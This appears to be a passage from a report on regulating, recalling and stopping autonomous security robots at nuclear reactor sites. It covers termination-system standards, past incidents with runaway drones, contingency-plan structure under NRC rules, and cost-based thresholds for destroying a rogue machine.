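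CNSC, ONR and NRC use a similar grid in their joint paper, plotting the significance of a failure against the degree of autonomy. Their grid explicitly covers security as well as safety. An automated sentry that fired without approval would fall in the most demanding corner, where a failure could have serious effects and people have too little time to check the output. The regulators add that no method exists to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. An owner therefore cannot enter a failure rate for the AI in the assurance case. Confidence has to come from the rest of the system, such as conventional equipment that limits what the AI can do.

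### Whether the rules cover security robots

A patrol robot does not cool a reactor or shut it down, so it would not normally count as safety equipment. The owner would still have to show that the robot cannot interfere with such equipment, for example by hitting a pipe or jamming a door that operators need in an emergency. Adelard asks for a specific argument of this kind whenever someone claims that an AI system has no effect on safety.

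US cybersecurity rules for power reactors cover computers that perform security functions as well as those that perform safety functions. The NRC's proposed guarding rule would also require plants to keep security equipment reliable and to test it. In Britain, ONR regulates both nuclear security and safety, and its approach to AI covers both. Regulators therefore have authority over security robots even when the robots are outside the safety classes, but the owners lack detailed guidance on the evidence such a robot would need.

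In the US, that guidance may take time. The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides and concluded in 2024 that the framework was "generally sufficient" for AI, with some gaps. The review found possible gaps in 71 of the guides, some of them concerning test programmes that may leave out AI (Dennis, 2025, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*). It recommended new guidance on testing for rare events and on designs that fail safely, and both would be directly relevant to guard robots.

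Dennis's working group at the NRC preferred guidance to new regulations, which it placed among the less desirable options. It said that without guidance, applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether an application is complete. According to Nuclear Engineering International, existing guides on software for safety-related uses were also adequate for AI, although extra guidance might be needed. Searches for newer NRC documents should include "super intelligence", which the agency now uses instead of "artificial intelligence". According to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page, an executive order of 29 September 2026 changed the term, and the new term refers to the same technology.

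In the project that ONR reported in April 2026, British regulators worked with nuclear companies on two uses of AI to interpret images. They found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with existing rules, though the report is not a formal regulatory position. Both relied on models that do one narrow task, which makes their answers easier for a person to check. This approach would suit a robot that picks out people in camera images much better than one that decides what to do about them.

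According to the same report, researchers commissioned by ONR found that nobody had yet identified suitable ways to assure the safety and security of AI where its failure would have significant consequences. They also found that AI could work in a wide range of nuclear applications if other technology backed it up. Together, these findings favour a patrol robot with a conventional monitor over an automated sentry.

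A guard robot's explanations of its decisions would not be enough to show that it can be trusted. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an exercise in which regulators, plant operators and technology experts examined an imaginary AI system for spotting faults in a reactor. They concluded that explanations alone are not enough where the consequences are serious, and suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or models based on physics. A comparable check for a guard robot might be to require that its radar and camera agree before it reports a person, though it would then miss more intruders.

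British law holds the site's operator accountable, whatever evidence the supplier provides. ONR warns that suppliers may be reluctant to share details of their models or training data, and that operators need enough expertise of their own to judge what they are buying. An operator that wants a guard robot would do well to negotiate a contract that includes the right to see test results, to refuse an update, and to have an independent team try to defeat the robot before it goes on patrol.

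## Stopping or destroying a machine that no longer obeys

A robot that has passed all its owner's tests can still drive somewhere nobody sent it. If its operators cannot recall it, it is a rogue machine, whether the cause is a fault, a mistaken identification, a hacker or a badly trained controller. The owner then needs a way to stop it that does not depend on the part that has gone wrong.

The table lists the five main ways, from the mildest to the most drastic.

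| Measure | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Command to stop | A working link, a robot that still obeys, and an operator who has noticed the problem | The robot ignores the command, or the person nearest to it has no way to send one |
| Automatic lost-link behaviour | A robot that recognises it has lost its link, and a preset action that is safe wherever it happens to be | The robot does not notice the loss, or the preset action goes wrong |
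| Independent cut-off of power or fuel | A switch that the main software cannot override, and brakes that work without power | The robot rolls on, or the switch trips by mistake |
| Built-in termination system | Its own receiver, battery and wiring, and a person who uses it in time | It shares a part with the failed controls, or goes off by mistake |
| Outside force | Someone close enough, with a suitable weapon or barrier and a safe place to use it | The shot misses, or hits something else |

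### Stop commands, lost links and cut-offs

A stop command is the quickest and cheapest measure, but it works only if the right person can send it. In June 2025 an uncrewed US Navy boat overturned the boat that was towing it, according to DefenseScoop. According to an account quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled*, someone on the dock had accidentally sent a message disabling the lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode. The towboat's captain, now in the water, could not take control of it. The uncrewed boat turned back and sped towards him, until another captain steered his own boat between them and a third crew pulled the man out. The incident lasted about three minutes.

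The person on the dock caused the problem, but the person in the most danger had no stop button. A site could give every guard who works near a robot a small stop transmitter. Each extra transmitter increases the chance that one is lost, stolen or pressed by accident, but an unnecessary stop usually interrupts a patrol for only a few minutes.

If the link fails completely, the robot has to act by itself, so designers must choose how long it waits before treating the link as lost. With the brakes assumed in earlier examples, a robot moving at 32 kilometres an hour would cover 44 metres during a 5-second wait and another 27 while stopping. A 1-second wait would cut the total from 71 metres to 36, but the robot might then halt every time it passed behind a building. Anyone who jammed the radio could also halt the whole patrol. A halted patrol is still better than several robots that nobody can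 control, provided the site treats a sudden halt as a possible attack.

Aircraft cannot simply stop, so their lost-link behaviour is more complicated and can fail in more ways. A US Predator drone lost contact with its ground station in May 2009 and never returned to its base. Investigators presumed it had crashed but found no crash site, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). In August 2023 a larger drone, an MQ-9 Reaper, lost its incoming signal just as it touched down and, as designed, automatically began to take off again for another landing attempt. The crew did not adapt quickly enough. The U.S. Air Force found that they mishandled the throttle and pitch, and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

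A robot can also fail to detect that its operator has lost control of it. Its radio may still be receiving a signal even though the commands no longer reach the wheels. A fail-safe that checks only for a signal would not trigger in this case.

A cut-off avoids most of these problems by removing the power or fuel. The best brake for a ground robot is probably one that a spring applies and electric power holds open, so that the robot stops when the power is cut. An ordinary powered brake would stop working when the motor did, and the robot could roll away on a slope.

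A cut-off can also act by accident. The Reaper has a valve that shuts off the engine's fuel when the crew commands a shutdown. In August 2025 that valve probably closed by itself in flight because a wire had rubbed against the surrounding metal and sent a stray voltage, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*. The engine stopped, and four attempts to restart it failed. The manufacturer reproduced the fuel readings in its laboratory by suddenly closing the valve, which is good evidence, though nobody could examine the actual parts.

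### Why termination systems are separate from the controls

Test ranges have the most experience building machines that people can destroy on purpose, because a missile or target drone that leaves the range could hit a town. A termination system is equipment built into a machine that lets its operators stop or destroy it on command. The current American rules are in the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which applies whenever a range's safety office decides a vehicle needs one.

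The standard requires the termination system to keep working if any other system on the vehicle fails. It must have its own main power supply. On a drone with an autopilot, it must also have a separate command link that takes priority over the ordinary controls. The ordinary link may serve as a second way to end the flight, but it must not be able to override the separate link. If both links used the same receiver, a single fault could stop the drone from responding to steering commands and to the termination command.

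The range also keeps the people separate. Its safety staff control the termination console, and the team flying the vehicle may not activate anything without their approval. That team has spent months preparing the test, so it may want to give the vehicle another few seconds to recover. At a guarded site, a shift supervisor who is short of staff might be just as reluctant to stop a patrol robot. The owner could let any guard stop a robot but require a second person's approval to restart it.

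The standard requires a reliability of at least 0.999 with 95 percent confidence. By the rule for clean trials, proving this directly would take about 3,000 successful terminations in a row, too many to carry out on real aircraft. The Range Commanders Council instead treats the figure as met if the system follows the design rules and passes its component tests and pre-flight checks, so the 0.999 is mostly an engineering judgement rather than a measured success rate.

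Two termination paths can achieve that figure with fairly ordinary parts, but only if they fail independently. Suppose each path fails 3 times in 100. Both would fail together 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 of the time, which is just good enough. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, the beta-factor model gives

0.1 × 0.03 + (0.9 × 0.03)² ≈ 0.0037

or about 1 failure in 270, nearly four times too many. This is why the standard wants the two paths as far apart as possible, for example on opposite sides of the vehicle, with separate cables, connectors and power.

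The standard notes that moving an aircraft's control surfaces so that it can no longer fly may be a better way to terminate it than an explosion. It also accepts parachutes and engine shutdown in some cases. Whatever the method, the action must be irrevocable and the debris must not endanger any protected area. A ground robot can meet the same goal much more gently because it can stop without falling on anyone.

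### Why a self-destruct device is a hazard and a target

An explosive charge would stop a rogue robot very reliably, but the robot would carry it every day past guards, into the repair shop and onto its charging station. Missile range standards reduce this danger with safe-and-arm devices, which keep the explosive from firing until someone deliberately arms it. This works well for a missile, whose charge needs to be armed only for a few minutes over an empty range. A guard robot's charge would have to be armed on every patrol, since nobody can predict when the robot will go rogue.

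Having two paths makes accidents more likely. Suppose ten robots each have two firing paths, and each path has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of going off by mistake. Over 20 years

chance of at least one accidental explosion = 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. The designers could require both paths to agree before the charge fires, which would make accidents very rare. But then either path could block a real termination, and with paths that each fail 3 times in 100, the system would fail about 6 percent of the time. The standard deals with this conflict by forbidding any single fault that could either block the termination or set it off in a way that creates an unacceptable danger.

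A self-destruct device is also a target for attackers. Anyone who gained control of its command link could destroy all of a site's robots at once, or set off a charge while a robot was next to a guard. A thief might want the explosive itself. An attacker who misused an ordinary stop command would do less damage, because the guards can restart a stopped robot.

A second receiver that disconnects the motors and lets springs apply the brakes would give a ground robot most of the benefit of an explosive charge with little of the danger. Because a mistaken stop does little harm, either of two paths could be enough to trigger it. Explosives are easier to justify for a machine that must not fall into enemy hands, but even then people can often destroy it afterwards.

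### The Battle of Palmdale

When built-in measures fail, or a machine has none, someone has to stop it from outside. On 16 August 1956 the US Navy launched an F6F-5K Hellcat, an old fighter converted into a target drone, from Point Mugu in California. It stopped responding to radio commands and turned towards Los Angeles. Experts thought either the ground transmitter or the aircraft's receiver had failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Battle of Palmdale'*, which retells the newspaper's 1956 reports.

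Two Air Force F-89D Scorpion jets caught up with the drone, and their crews waited for it to reach unpopulated ground. According to *The Battle of Palmdale*, by the X-Hunters, two researchers who locate old crash sites, a design fault kept the jets' automatic system from firing during turns, and the drone was turning almost constantly. The crews decided to aim by eye, but someone had removed the gun sights a month earlier because the automatic system was supposed to make them unnecessary. In three passes the jets fired all 208 of their rockets and missed with every one.

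The rockets came down across northern Los Angeles County and started fires that burned roughly 200 to 240 hectares, depending on the account. Five hundred firefighters took two days to control them. One fire came within 100 yards (about 90 metres) of an explosives plant, and five days later 175 rockets were still missing, according to Cougar News. Fragments went through two houses and damaged a car, but nobody was hurt. The drone ran out of fuel and crashed in the desert, cutting some power lines as it fell.

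With hindsight, doing nothing would have caused less damage. But the drone had already crossed Los Angeles once, and the crews could not know where it would run out of fuel. The choice of weapon is easier to criticise. The Air Force had bought the unguided rockets to fire in large numbers at formations of Soviet bombers, and they were poorly suited to hitting one small aircraft above people's homes.

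Today's range standard would require a converted fighter like the Hellcat to have at least one system for ending the flight that works independently of its controls. With such a system, safety staff could have ended the flight near the coast if they had acted before the plane turned inland.

### The Reaper over Afghanistan

On 13 September 2009 an American crew lost control of an armed Reaper on a combat mission. The aircraft kept flying towards the edge of Afghan airspace, so a piloted aircraft shot it down over a remote area in the north, according to U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009). No civilian injuries were reported. An Air Force spokesman said commanders gave the order only after trying every way to regain control, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*. He also knew of no similar incident, according to Harwood's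 *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*.

Citing military logs that were later leaked, Chivers, Gall and colleagues report in *View Is Bleaker Than Official Portrayal of War in Afghanistan* that the Reaper's satellite link suddenly came back after an F-15E fighter destroyed its engine with a Sidewinder missile. It was too late to save the aircraft, so the controllers steered it into a mountainside. The Air Force's announcement on the day of the crash left this out.

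The decision to destroy the Reaper was defensible, although the Air Force might have kept the $13 million aircraft if the link had returned a few minutes earlier. The Reaper was carrying missiles and bombs towards Tajikistan. The pilot had already tried repeatedly to reconnect, and nobody had reason to expect the link to recover.

This was much easier than the chase in 1956 because commanders had a clear deadline at the border, the ground below was nearly empty, the fighter had a guided missile, and the aircraft was flying steadily along a predictable course. Anyone trying to stop a rogue robot at a crowded site would have few of these advantages.

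### The drone that hit USS Chancellorsville

On 16 November 2013 the cruiser USS Chancellorsville was testing its ability to track incoming missiles off the coast of California. A control team at Point Mugu flew a target drone straight at the ship and then ordered it to turn away, but it did not turn. It hit the ship, making a 3-foot (90-centimetre) hole and starting a fire that gave two sailors minor burns. Repairs took about six months and cost $30 million, according to NBC San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship*, which summarises the Navy's investigation.

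The investigation, which USNI News published, put most of the blame on the control system. Quotations in *Chancellorsville Drone Strike Accident* (2019), a Navy Matters blog post very critical of the Navy, show that the system's incorrect configuration had greatly increased message traffic on its network and made it unstable. The control team had seen the system fail or behave oddly several times that day but launched the drone anyway and did not warn the ship.

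The drone struck the ship at 13:14:00, and the test conductor did not call "Rogue Drone" until 17 seconds later. The ship's weapons system had recommended firing at the drone as it approached, but the crew did not fire.

Earlier exercises help explain their hesitation. When a drone turned away, the ship's display often kept showing it as inbound for a while. Operators call this a coasting track, in which the computer extends the target's last known course until it gets better data. The crew had therefore learned that a drone that seemed to be coming straight at them had probably turned already, but this time the display was right.

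The crew may also have worried about debris. A reader's comment on the blog quotes the investigation as saying that many sailors believed shooting such a drone within 2 nautical miles would damage the ship. The investigators recommended an analysis of whether this was true. Crews needed to decide much sooner if the belief was right, and had a bad reason to hold fire if it was wrong.

Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, concluded that almost everyone had thought a collision extremely unlikely and had concentrated on collecting data. He called this "false confidence in the system". The Navy took administrative action against the captain and three other crew members. Claims Journal (2014) reports that the control tower was also slow to react.

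A separate termination system would have helped only if someone had used it, but the people on land who could have commanded it did not recognise the emergency until 17 seconds after it was over.

### Keeping a lost machine out of enemy hands

Shooting down a drone does not destroy everything in it. In October 2024 a Russian S-70 Okhotnik, a stealth drone weighing more than 20 tonnes, came down near Kostyantynivka in eastern Ukraine. The BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* reports that a Russian Su-57 fighter had apparently chased the drone and shot it down. Analysts think the Russians had lost control of it, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming, and wanted to keep Ukraine from getting it. Neither government had commented, so the motive and the loss of control are inferences.

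If that was the aim, the attempt mostly failed, because Ukrainian investigators soon reached the wreckage. Photographs alone suggested to one aviation expert that the drone was less stealthy than its makers claimed, because its round engine nozzle and many rivets would show up on radar. The drone may have been the most advanced of about four prototypes.

The drone fell about 20 kilometres from the front line. At 500 knots it would have covered that distance in 78 seconds, so shooting it down a minute and a half earlier might have brought it down on Russian-held ground. The pilot may have spent that time trying to restore contact. If so, the pilot took the same risk that American commanders had to weigh in 2009.

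By contrast, the crew of the Reaper whose fuel valve probably closed in August 2025 kept control of it until it was below 2,000 feet (600 metres), when they lost the link. They had chosen an isolated patch of flat ground somewhere in or near the Middle East and were gliding it down. The aircraft was still armed, and its landing gear collapsed on landing. American forces removed the sensitive equipment and demolished the rest on the spot, at a total loss of $23.6 million.

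The U.S. Air Force does not explain how it destroyed the aircraft. American forces often bomb disabled aircraft to keep them from an enemy, according to White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*. In a similar emergency over Africa in 2020, commanders instead told the crew of a Reaper with a severe fuel leak to crash it as hard as possible so that nobody could recover it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Crew Ordered to Crash MQ-9 in Africa in June 2020*.

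A soft landing gives the owner a chance to recover the machine and remove its secrets, but an enemy who gets there first can take both. Destroying the machine also destroys evidence that investigators could use. The 2025 board had to work out the cause from data logs and laboratory tests because it had no engine to examine. For most patrol robots, encrypting the stored maps and passwords, and changing the site's codes when a robot goes missing, would be better protection than any explosive.

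### How much time there is to decide

A drone flying at 500 knots covers a nautical mile in 7.2 seconds (3,600 / 500). If a ship's crew notices it 5 nautical miles away, they have 36 seconds to understand the problem, get permission and hit it.

At its top speed of 515 knots, the target drone would have covered the last 2 nautical miles to USS Chancellorsville in 14 seconds. The "Rogue Drone" call would have had to come about 31 seconds earlier than it did to reach the crew before the drone was within 2 nautical miles. Even then, the crew would have had no time to aim and fire before the drone came close enough for them to fear its debris.

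Ground robots are far slower, but the people they might hit are much closer. At 20 miles (32 kilometres) an hour, a robot covers 100 metres in about 11 seconds. It also needs room to brake, so

time left to decide = (distance − stopping distance) / speed

With the same brakes as before, a robot heading for a person 100 metres away gives its operator the following times.

| Speed | Time to cover 100 metres | Stopping distance | Time left to send the stop command |
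|---|---|---|---|
| 20 miles an hour | 11 seconds | 27 metres | 8 seconds |
| 10 miles an hour | 22 seconds | 8 metres | 21 seconds |
| 3.5 miles an hour (walking pace) | 64 seconds | 1.4 metres | 63 seconds |

Halving the speed from 20 miles an hour gives the operator more than twice as long to respond. A speed limit is therefore one of the most useful stopping measures, although it takes effect before anything has gone wrong.

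If the robot were moving at full speed, an operator who took 4 seconds to notice it and 3 more to check another camera would have 1 second left. That is too little time to send a stop command, see whether it worked, and then find someone who could authorise the cut-off. Trying the five measures in order therefore makes sense only if the machine is slow or far away. When it is close to people, the operator should use the stop command and the cut-off together.

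How sure the operator needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Acting is worthwhile when

probability of harm > cost of acting / cost of the harm

If stopping a robot wastes $100 of guards' time and a serious collision would cost $1 million, the operator should stop it whenever the chance of a collision is above 1 in 10,000, which in practice means at the first sign of anything odd. The cruiser's repairs cost $30 million, so if the drone was worth $500,000, shooting it down would have been worthwhile at any chance of a collision above 1 in 60, leaving aside the danger to the crew and the risk from debris.

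Under the same formula, anyone firing at something that may have people in it must be much more certain first. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American fighter jets in 2024, hitting one and forcing its crew to eject. If a site wants its guards to act fast against robots, the action they take should therefore be harmless.

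### What carries over to ground robots

Disbelief was the most damaging problem in the 2013 accident, and it would probably affect a guard site just as badly. Guards who have watched a robot complete a thousand patrols will expect the next one to be normal. The other cases give less evidence of disbelief. In 1956 the Navy called for help within minutes, but the weapon failed.

Unclear authority was most obvious in the boat accident, where the people in control were on the dock, away from the danger on the water. It also contributed to the 2013 accident, because the ship's crew was waiting for a warning from people on land who had not shared what they knew. In Afghanistan, commanders had a fixed line that the Reaper must not cross and an aircraft ready to stop it. A site could likewise decide beforehand which boundary crossings and speeds require an immediate stop, so that no one has to prove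 first that the robot no longer obeys.

Late decisions also had different causes. The Chancellorsville crew did not recognise the danger in time, while the Russian pilot may have recognised it and hoped to save the drone. Better alarms would help with only the first problem. A cut-off that leaves the machine intact should also lead to earlier decisions, because people delay less when stopping a machine does not destroy it.

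The engineering of range safety applies less well to ground robots. An aircraft disabled in flight will fall, so range safety staff spend much of their effort on where the debris will land. A ground robot can stop where it is, and a ditch, a closed gate or a heavy vehicle can block it. But range staff can clear people out of the danger area before a test, while a guard robot works among people every day. Buildings may also hide the robot from its operator, and patrol robots can be hard to tell apart.

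Gunfire is an even worse option on the ground than it was over Palmdale. Guards would shoot horizontally, near colleagues and equipment, at a machine that may keep rolling after a hit. If the robot is unarmed and moving slowly, getting people out of its way and closing a gate is almost always safer. Guards might have no choice but to shoot an armed robot, which is one more reason for its designers to give the gun a separate cut-off from the wheels.

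Each of these accidents also involved only one machine, and nobody is known to have steered any of the machines against its owners. A hacker who controlled a robot's main computer could make it ignore stop commands and behave as if its link were intact. The first two measures might then fail, leaving the hardware cut-off, the termination system and outside force. If the same flaw affected six robots, the guards would have to stop all six in the time they might have planned for one. A cut-off that works on every robot at once would solve that problem, but it would also be the control an attacker would most want to reach.

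These few accidents became famous because something went badly wrong or a fighter pilot had to step in. They can't show how often stop commands and termination systems work, since a drone that drops into the sea on command rarely makes the news. A site owner would learn more from unannounced drills in which a robot, with its speed limited and nobody in its path, is set to ignore its first stop command. Timing the guards would show whether they could act within the 8 seconds that a fast robot leaves them.

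## Planning for a rogue robot on a reactor site

A guard with 8 seconds to stop a robot has no time to find out who may give the order. American reactor sites already settle such questions beforehand in a safeguards contingency plan, which sets out who will do what if attackers, up to and including those in the design basis threat, try to sabotage the plant. A site with guard robots could plan in the same way for one of them going rogue.

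### What a safeguards contingency plan contains

Appendix C to Part 73 of the NRC's rules divides the plan into five parts, both in FindLaw's copy and in an August 2026 copy on CustomsMobile. The right-hand column gives invented examples of what each part might contain for a rogue robot.

| Part | What the rule requires | Possible entry for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Background | The dangers the plan covers and how the site organises its response | A guard robot that nobody can recall, whatever the cause |
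| Generic planning base | The events that start and end a response, and the aim of each response | Start when a robot ignores a stop command; end when it has no power and staff have checked the others |
| Licensee planning base | Facts about the site, such as its chain of command, layout, equipment, police support and legal limits on force | A map of where robots may go and where nobody may shoot |
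| Responsibility matrix | Who makes each decision and takes each action | Any guard may stop a robot, but only the security supervisor may order its destruction |
| Implementing procedures | Detailed steps for each person | Which switch to press and whom to call |

The owner does not have to send the procedures to the NRC for approval, although inspectors may check them. This suits procedures for stopping robots, which may change with each new model.

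Appendix C also requires the owner to ensure that staff can complete the planned actions under the conditions the plan assumes. If the plan relies on the operator to stop the robot, someone would have to test whether the operator can do so at night, in bad weather and while dealing with other alarms.

eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* requires owners to review their whole security programme at least every two years, and within a year of any equipment change that could weaken security. Buying a fleet of robots would probably count as such a change. But a year is a long time to run them without a plan for stopping them, so a sensible owner would write one before the first patrol.

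### Whether any public rule covers a site's own robot

A search of public sources found no rule, guide or plan that deals with a reactor site's own robot turning hostile. The search covered the main rule on guarding reactors, much of the June 2026 proposal, and Appendix C. It did not include guidance from the IAEA, the Energy Department or the Defense Department, any of which may address this.

The NRC may also cover rogue robots in documents that the public cannot see. Its two most relevant draft guides, on contingency plans and on physical protection, contain sensitive security information, so the NRC gives them only to people with a need to know. Neither is among the 13 drafts in the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026). Plants keep their own plans secret too. An old public NRC guide contains a sample contingency plan, but it is for plants that process nuclear fuel, not for reactors.

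The rules' general wording probably covers some cases. Guards must respond to signs of tampering and to an unauthorised vehicle that gets through a barrier, so they would have to respond if a captured robot broke into a vital area. It is less clear that they would have to respond if a software fault sent a robot circling the car park.

The rules on vehicles are hard to apply to robots. Inside the protected area, the fenced part of the site around the reactor, an authorised person must operate or escort each vehicle, and staff must remove the keys or otherwise disable it when it is not in use. The eCFR text does not specify whether a patrol robot counts as a vehicle. If a robot does count, its owner would need to establish who is "operating" it when it steers itself, and whether it is disabled if it can leave its charger unaided.

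A site must notify the NRC within 15 minutes of starting a security response to an imminent or actual hostile action, according to CustomsMobile's *Notification of physical security events*. For the first hour, staff may be unable to tell whether a robot is misbehaving because of a hacker's command, which is a hostile action, or a broken gearbox, which is not. The plan could require staff to report any robot that ignores a stop command as possibly hostile and correct the report later if necessary.

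### Why force is riskier near a reactor

Bullets that miss a robot, or pass through it, may hit something the plant needs. Under the rules, vital equipment must normally be behind at least two physical barriers, and the control room must resist bullets. But designers chose those barriers to keep attackers out, and not every wall or fence will stop a bullet. The plant may also need outdoor pipes, cables and transformers to operate, even if losing them would not endanger the public.

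The rule on training guards covers force against people. Guards learn to use deadly force when they reasonably believe it necessary to defend themselves or others, or when the law otherwise allows it. A robot is company property, so a guard might hesitate to shoot a $200,000 machine if unsure whether that is allowed. A contingency plan can remove that doubt by marking areas where guards may fire at a robot on the supervisor's order and areas where they may never fire at one.

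Damaging a robot can also start a fire. Most battery-powered robots use lithium-ion cells, which can overheat when pierced or crushed, give off toxic and flammable gas, and reignite after the fire seems to be out. A diesel robot carries fuel that can burn. The best place to stop either kind is open ground, away from cables, air intakes and doors that people may need. Charging stations raise the same concern because several batteries stand together there every night.

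Radio jammers and microwave weapons avoid the bullets but may disturb the plant's electronics. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.180, its main guidance on electromagnetic interference, recommends keeping portable transmitters far enough from safety equipment that the electric field there does not exceed 4 volts per metre. It calculates the distance as

distance in metres = √(30 × effective power in watts) / 4

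A 5-watt handheld radio has to stay about 3 metres away, and a 100-watt transmitter about 14 metres. A directional antenna concentrates its signal, so its effective power can be far higher than the power it draws. At an effective 10,000 watts the distance is 137 metres, which would rule out using it on much of a small site. The limit includes a safety margin, so equipment would not necessarily fail at that distance. Short, intense pulses may affect electronics differently from ordinary radio signals, so an owner would need to test them separately.

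Jamming has other drawbacks. US law generally bars private companies from operating jammers. A jammer could also block the guards' radios, and the rules require every guard on duty to be able to stay in contact with both alarm stations. Jamming would help only if the robot stopped when it lost its link.

Someone who knows the reactor therefore has to help choose the means of stopping a robot. The NRC's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* require owners to assess how a change might harm safety or security before they make it. This includes new equipment and procedures, as well as unplanned work. If safety and security conflict, the owner must tell the staff concerned and act to protect both, according to FindLaw's page of the same title. For example, the security manager might want the robots' charging station beside a sheltered wall, but the reactor staff might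 know that important cables run behind it.

The June proposal would shorten this rule to one sentence and leave the details to guidance. The basic duty would remain, but an inspector would have less explicit text to cite if an owner forgot to ask the reactor staff.

### When destroying the robot is worthwhile

Suppose a robot has left its route and could do $50 million of damage. Under the earlier rule for stopping a machine, destroying the robot is worthwhile if the chance that it is rogue exceeds the cost of destroying it divided by the loss averted.

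If destroying the robot costs $0.2 million, roughly the price of a robot dog, the threshold is 0.2 / 50 = 0.4 percent. The guards should then destroy it even if there is a 99 percent chance that nothing serious is wrong. If the cost is $5 million, including damage nearby, the threshold rises to 10 percent.

A stray bullet could plausibly cost a reactor's owner about $5 million. If it forced a 1,000-megawatt reactor to shut down for five days, the owner would lose 120,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, worth $4.8 million at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour.

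These thresholds assume that the only alternative to shooting is doing nothing. If cutting the robot's power would stop it nine times in ten, shooting it straight away averts only $5 million of the $50 million in damage, because the cut-off would probably have averted the rest. The lower threshold becomes 0.2 / 5 = 4 percent. If shooting would cause $5 million of damage nearby, shooting first is not worthwhile even when the robot is certainly rogue. In that case, shooting is worthwhile only if the cut-off has failed or there is no time to try it.

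The probability is the hardest figure to estimate. Suppose that 1 patrol in 10,000 involves a rogue robot, that 90 percent of rogue robots leave their route, and that healthy robots also do so on 1 percent of patrols, perhaps to avoid a parked van. Then

probability that a straying robot is rogue = 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999) ≈ 0.9 percent

This is above the lower threshold of 0.4 percent, so an owner who followed the simple rule would shoot a robot that was 99 percent likely to be harmless. The guards can learn much more by sending a stop command first. If half of all rogue robots ignore the command, but only 1 in 1,000 healthy robots does, a straying robot that ignores it is about 82 percent likely to be rogue, well above even the 10 percent threshold. A stop command is therefore worth sending even when it may not work, if there is time to see the result.

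The rule could give the wrong answer because it counts every loss in money, even though a guard's death or a release of radioactivity is more than a financial loss. It also assumes that the shot will disable the robot. If the chance of that is only 50 percent, the expected loss averted is halved and both thresholds double.

The owner also pays for the robot, while people outside the fence would suffer from a radioactive release, so an owner who counts only the company's own losses will wait too long to act. The robot may be misbehaving because an attack has begun, in which case guards busy shooting at it may not see the attackers.

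Nobody could do these sums in 8 seconds. They are useful for writing the plan, when there is time to argue about the figures and turn them into simple triggers. For example, the plan could cut power to any robot that crosses a painted line and ignores a stop command, and guards could shoot it only if it keeps moving towards people or important equipment.

### What the plan must settle in advance

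Someone must have the authority to order a robot's destruction, and the obvious choice is the security supervisor in charge of the guards on site. The June proposal would allow a plant to direct its guards from elsewhere. In that case, the supervisor might lose contact with the site during the same failure that made the robot dangerous, so the plan would need a deputy on site.

Finding someone to operate the robot is harder. Alarm station operators must not have other duties that interfere with watching alarms, and armed responders must not have duties that interfere with fighting off an attack. An owner who wanted either group to supervise robots would have to show that the extra work did not interfere. In an emergency it probably would, since a robot can go wrong just as the alarms start.

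Staff then need a warning they will understand at once. A short phrase that means "get out of the robot's way", along with the robot's location, is better than a description of the fault. The warning also has to reach the control room, contractors without radios and any police on their way. If the robots and the guards' radios share a network, a loudspeaker or siren gives the site a second way to warn people.

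The plan must also state which measures to take first, and how close a robot has to get before a guard sends the stop command and cuts the power at the same time.

One rogue robot is also a reason to stop the others, because they may have the same fault or have been compromised by the same intruder. If one of a site's six robots goes rogue, replacing the other five with one guard each for 24 hours costs about $8,600, at $72 an hour for a guard who costs $150,000 a year. With $50 million at stake, that is worthwhile if the chance that the others are affected exceeds about 1 in 5,800. Until staff know the cause, the chance is almost certainly higher.

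The rules already take this approach to keys and passwords. If staff even suspect that someone has compromised one, the owner must take compensatory measures and change or disable it. A rogue robot may hold passwords to the site's network or codes that open gates, so the guards should cancel those as well as stop the machine.

Staff could then move the robots, with their power off, to a place where a battery fire would do little harm. Technicians would compare each robot's software and settings with a trusted copy, look for the same worn parts, and check who had sent it commands. The eCFR rule requires a test before any security equipment returns to service after a repair or failure. As with a software update, restarting one robot first would be safer than restarting all six together. Buying two makes of robot would reduce the chance of losing the whole fleet, but the site would need two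 sets of spare parts and training.

Withdrawing the robot fleet leaves a gap in security, which an attacker might create deliberately by causing a false alarm about the robots. The site should therefore be on higher alert while they are out of use. The owner must have compensatory measures in place within a time set in the security plan. Under the proposed reporting rule, the site would have to notify the NRC within 8 hours if the owner missed that deadline and the gap could let someone in undetected.

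Covering six routes around the clock in 12-hour shifts takes 12 guards a day. A site near a town might call in off-duty staff within an hour, but a remote one might have to wait for the next flight. A fixed camera or temporary sensor may protect a stretch of fence as well as a guard on foot would. If the security plan never relied on the robots, their absence may require no compensatory measure.

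Finally, the plan has to protect the evidence. Owners must already track failures in their protection and prevent them from happening again, which is difficult if the only record of a failure is destroyed. A robot's records may be lost if it is destroyed, so it should continuously copy its commands, position and camera pictures to a separate computer that it cannot alter. After a shutdown, technicians should disconnect the robot from the network and copy its memory before anyone restarts it or installs an update. The owner may also need a contract that bars the manufacturer from erasing data remotely.

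### Whether the savings survive

An owner who must keep enough guards to replace or defeat the robots may question whether they were worth buying. Suppose six robots take over six round-the-clock patrol posts. At 4.2 guards per post and $150,000 per guard, each post costs $630,000 a year, so removing all six saves $3.78 million a year. If the robots need one operator's post, also at $630,000 a year, and cost $480,000 a year to buy and maintain, the site saves $2.67 million a year before paying for any reserve guards.

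| Reserve posts kept for the robots | Yearly saving |
|---|---|
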